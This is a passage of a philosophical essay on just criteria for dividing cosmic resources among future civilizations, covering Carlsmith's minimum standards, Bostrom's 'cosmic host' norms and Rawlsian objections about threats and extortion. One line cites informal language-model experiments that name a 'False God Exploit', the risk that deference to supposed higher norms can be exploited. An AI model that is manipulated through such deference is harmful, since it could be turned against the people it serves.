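Carlsmith would not let people torture anyone in their own backyard, including digital minds on a home computer. But he distinguishes stopping torture from improving other people's lives. He thinks someone who woke up in a civilization of peaceful paperclip makers, who never suffered but had little happiness, should mostly leave them alone. He also observes that when liberals cross a boundary, it is often to stop someone from violating another boundary inside it. The minimum can therefore be seen as drawing a boundary around each individual as well as each civilization.

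This works less well for children. As tailcalled points out, parents also override a child's wishes when they send her to school or have her vaccinated, so people distinguish these acts from abuse by the harm involved. A minimum standard therefore needs an account of harm, and civilizations will disagree about what counts as harm.

Suppose the settled civilization keeps ancient forests in which animals starve and eat each other. If the minimum covered all suffering, the civilization would fail it, though it has harmed nobody. The version above covers only suffering that a civilization inflicts or creates, so the civilization passes. But if the expanding civilization filled a thousand planets with new wildlife, its neighbours could argue that it had created miserable minds.

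The minimum may also be too lenient. The hierarchical civilization can qualify without giving its excluded members a vote, and a civilization of happy servants qualifies if none of them wants to leave. Someone who thinks political equality is part of justice will think this is a serious omission. A defender can reply that the criterion only determines who may receive resources, and that neighbours can still criticize a civilization that qualifies.

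Carlsmith is also open to tolerating AIs that may not be sentient. He doubts that our concept of consciousness is clear enough to decide who has rights, and he points out that aliens with a different concept might conclude that we lack what matters. Under the two-part criterion, others could still have to respect the borders of a civilization of unconscious reasoners, but the ban on torture would protect nobody inside it.

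Checking this criterion requires inspectors inside a civilization's territory, because telescopes can't show how it treats its minds. Many religious and communal doctrines also condemn torture, so the ban on it isn't distinctively liberal. The right to leave is closer to liberalism, because it puts an individual's wishes above those of the group.

### The norms of a cosmic host

All these standards come from the parties themselves, but Bostrom thinks there may already be norms they should follow. His *cosmic host* is the entity or group of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. Its members could be galactic civilizations, superintelligences, gods, or the operators of a simulation we live in. He thinks a host probably exists, partly because a large enough universe would contain many advanced civilizations, even if we could never reach them.

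A *good cosmic citizen* respects the host's norms, cooperates widely and doesn't insist too much on its own way. It may still be allowed to use some of its resources for its own purposes. Bostrom suggests that the host may prefer newcomers whose goals are easy to satisfy. He thinks humans would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. Under a linear doctrine the two options are equally good, so the expanding civilization's standing is doubtful.

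Bostrom gives both prudential and moral reasons for complying. The host might treat us according to how we behave, and it may understand morality better than we do. He compares us to a passenger in a sleeping compartment who is strong enough to close the window but leaves it open because the others want it open, to a guest who follows strange house rules, and to an immigrant who obeys laws she had no part in making.

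These comparisons fit some hosts much better than others. The passengers all breathe the same air, but what we do has no physical effect on a civilization too far away for us to reach, even if that civilization cares about it. We would be like guests if we lived in someone's simulation, but not if we settled galaxies that nobody else had ever visited.

The parties could use cosmic conformity as a criterion only if several assumptions are true:

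- Other advanced civilizations or similar beings exist.
- They care about what happens in places they do not control.
- They agree enough to have common norms.
- Those norms give newcomers a reason to comply.
- Newcomers can discover what the norms are.

If each of the five assumptions had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all are true would be about 33%. The second and third seem especially uncertain. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković suggested in 2017 that advanced civilizations might lie dormant until the universe is colder and computation takes less energy. Dormant civilizations would take no part in making norms, and might reject them when they woke up. Bostrom suggests that advanced minds could come to share values as they develop, or could predict one another's choices and coordinate without communicating. But such prediction works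 only if the minds reason in sufficiently similar ways, and nobody has observed any alien minds to check.

The fourth assumption depends on how the norms arose. Bostrom allows that they might reflect the preferences of the host's members, weighted by power. If the strongest members can impose a rule while giving up almost nothing, weaker civilizations have a prudential reason to obey it, but this doesn't make the rule fair.

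We can't check compliance with norms we don't know. Bostrom suggests keeping resources available until we can learn more, which is another argument for a reserve. Deference might also be easy to exploit. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, an informal set of experiments with language models, gives one model's term for this risk, the "False God Exploit".

Cosmic conformity doesn't covertly assume a liberal value, partly because it doesn't guarantee any particular value. If most of the host's members were crusaders, a good cosmic citizen might have to join the crusade. Very different minds could probably all accept only a few norms, such as keeping agreements and avoiding wasteful wars, and the boundary rule already covers much of this.

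### Fair terms and successful threats

Someone who shares Rawls's view could object that a thin criterion leaves out what makes a division just:

1. A thin criterion tests whether a civilization keeps to the terms, and perhaps how it treats its members.
2. A civilization can obtain the terms by a threat and then keep them perfectly.
3. To distinguish this from a just division, we need a standard of fairness that does not depend on what the parties accepted.
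4. Parties with no moral commitment to such a standard have no reason to follow it when a threat would gain them more.
5. So if the parties meet only a thin criterion, their division may be nothing more than a successful threat.

In the earlier bargaining example, B raised its share from 0.3 to 0.7 by threatening to torture minds that A cared about. If A gives in, B has no reason to torture anyone, and it never crosses the new border. It satisfies the boundary rule and the minimum standard for the next billion years while keeping everything it gained from the threat.

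The parties could add a ban on extortion, but they would need a baseline to distinguish a threat from a hard bargain. The open rule doesn't supply one, because "Everyone keeps whatever they can get by bargaining, including by threats" is also a general rule, and its shares never add up to more than the whole. This rule looks unacceptable only when the parties consider what they would agree to without knowing who could make the most effective threats. People who let that question limit their claims already have much of the commitment that Rawls wanted.

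Rawls's standard of decency is less vulnerable to this objection, because a people without aggressive aims would not have made B's threat. Rawls also expects decent peoples to honour fair terms with others. Decency is thinner than reasonableness mainly in what it requires of a people's beliefs and domestic institutions.

The objection therefore supports keeping the half of Rawls's definition that requires willingness to offer and keep fair terms, but not the half that requires accepting the burdens of judgment, because the settled civilization can despise everyone else's reasoning and still refuse to profit from threats.

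The argument also doesn't show that every recipient needs this commitment. A court can make a robber return what he stole even if he sees nothing wrong with robbery. If the parties who set and enforce the baseline care about fairness, they can admit others based on their conduct alone. This is riskier between civilizations than within a country, because nobody knows who will be strongest in a million years. The fair-minded parties would therefore need reliable enforcement in place before anyone leaves.

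An outvoted civilization might object that they are making a threat too, since it must accept their baseline or get nothing. They can answer that the baseline also limits their own shares, and they can defend it without relying on their doctrine or strength. B can defend its 0.7 only by pointing out that A agreed.
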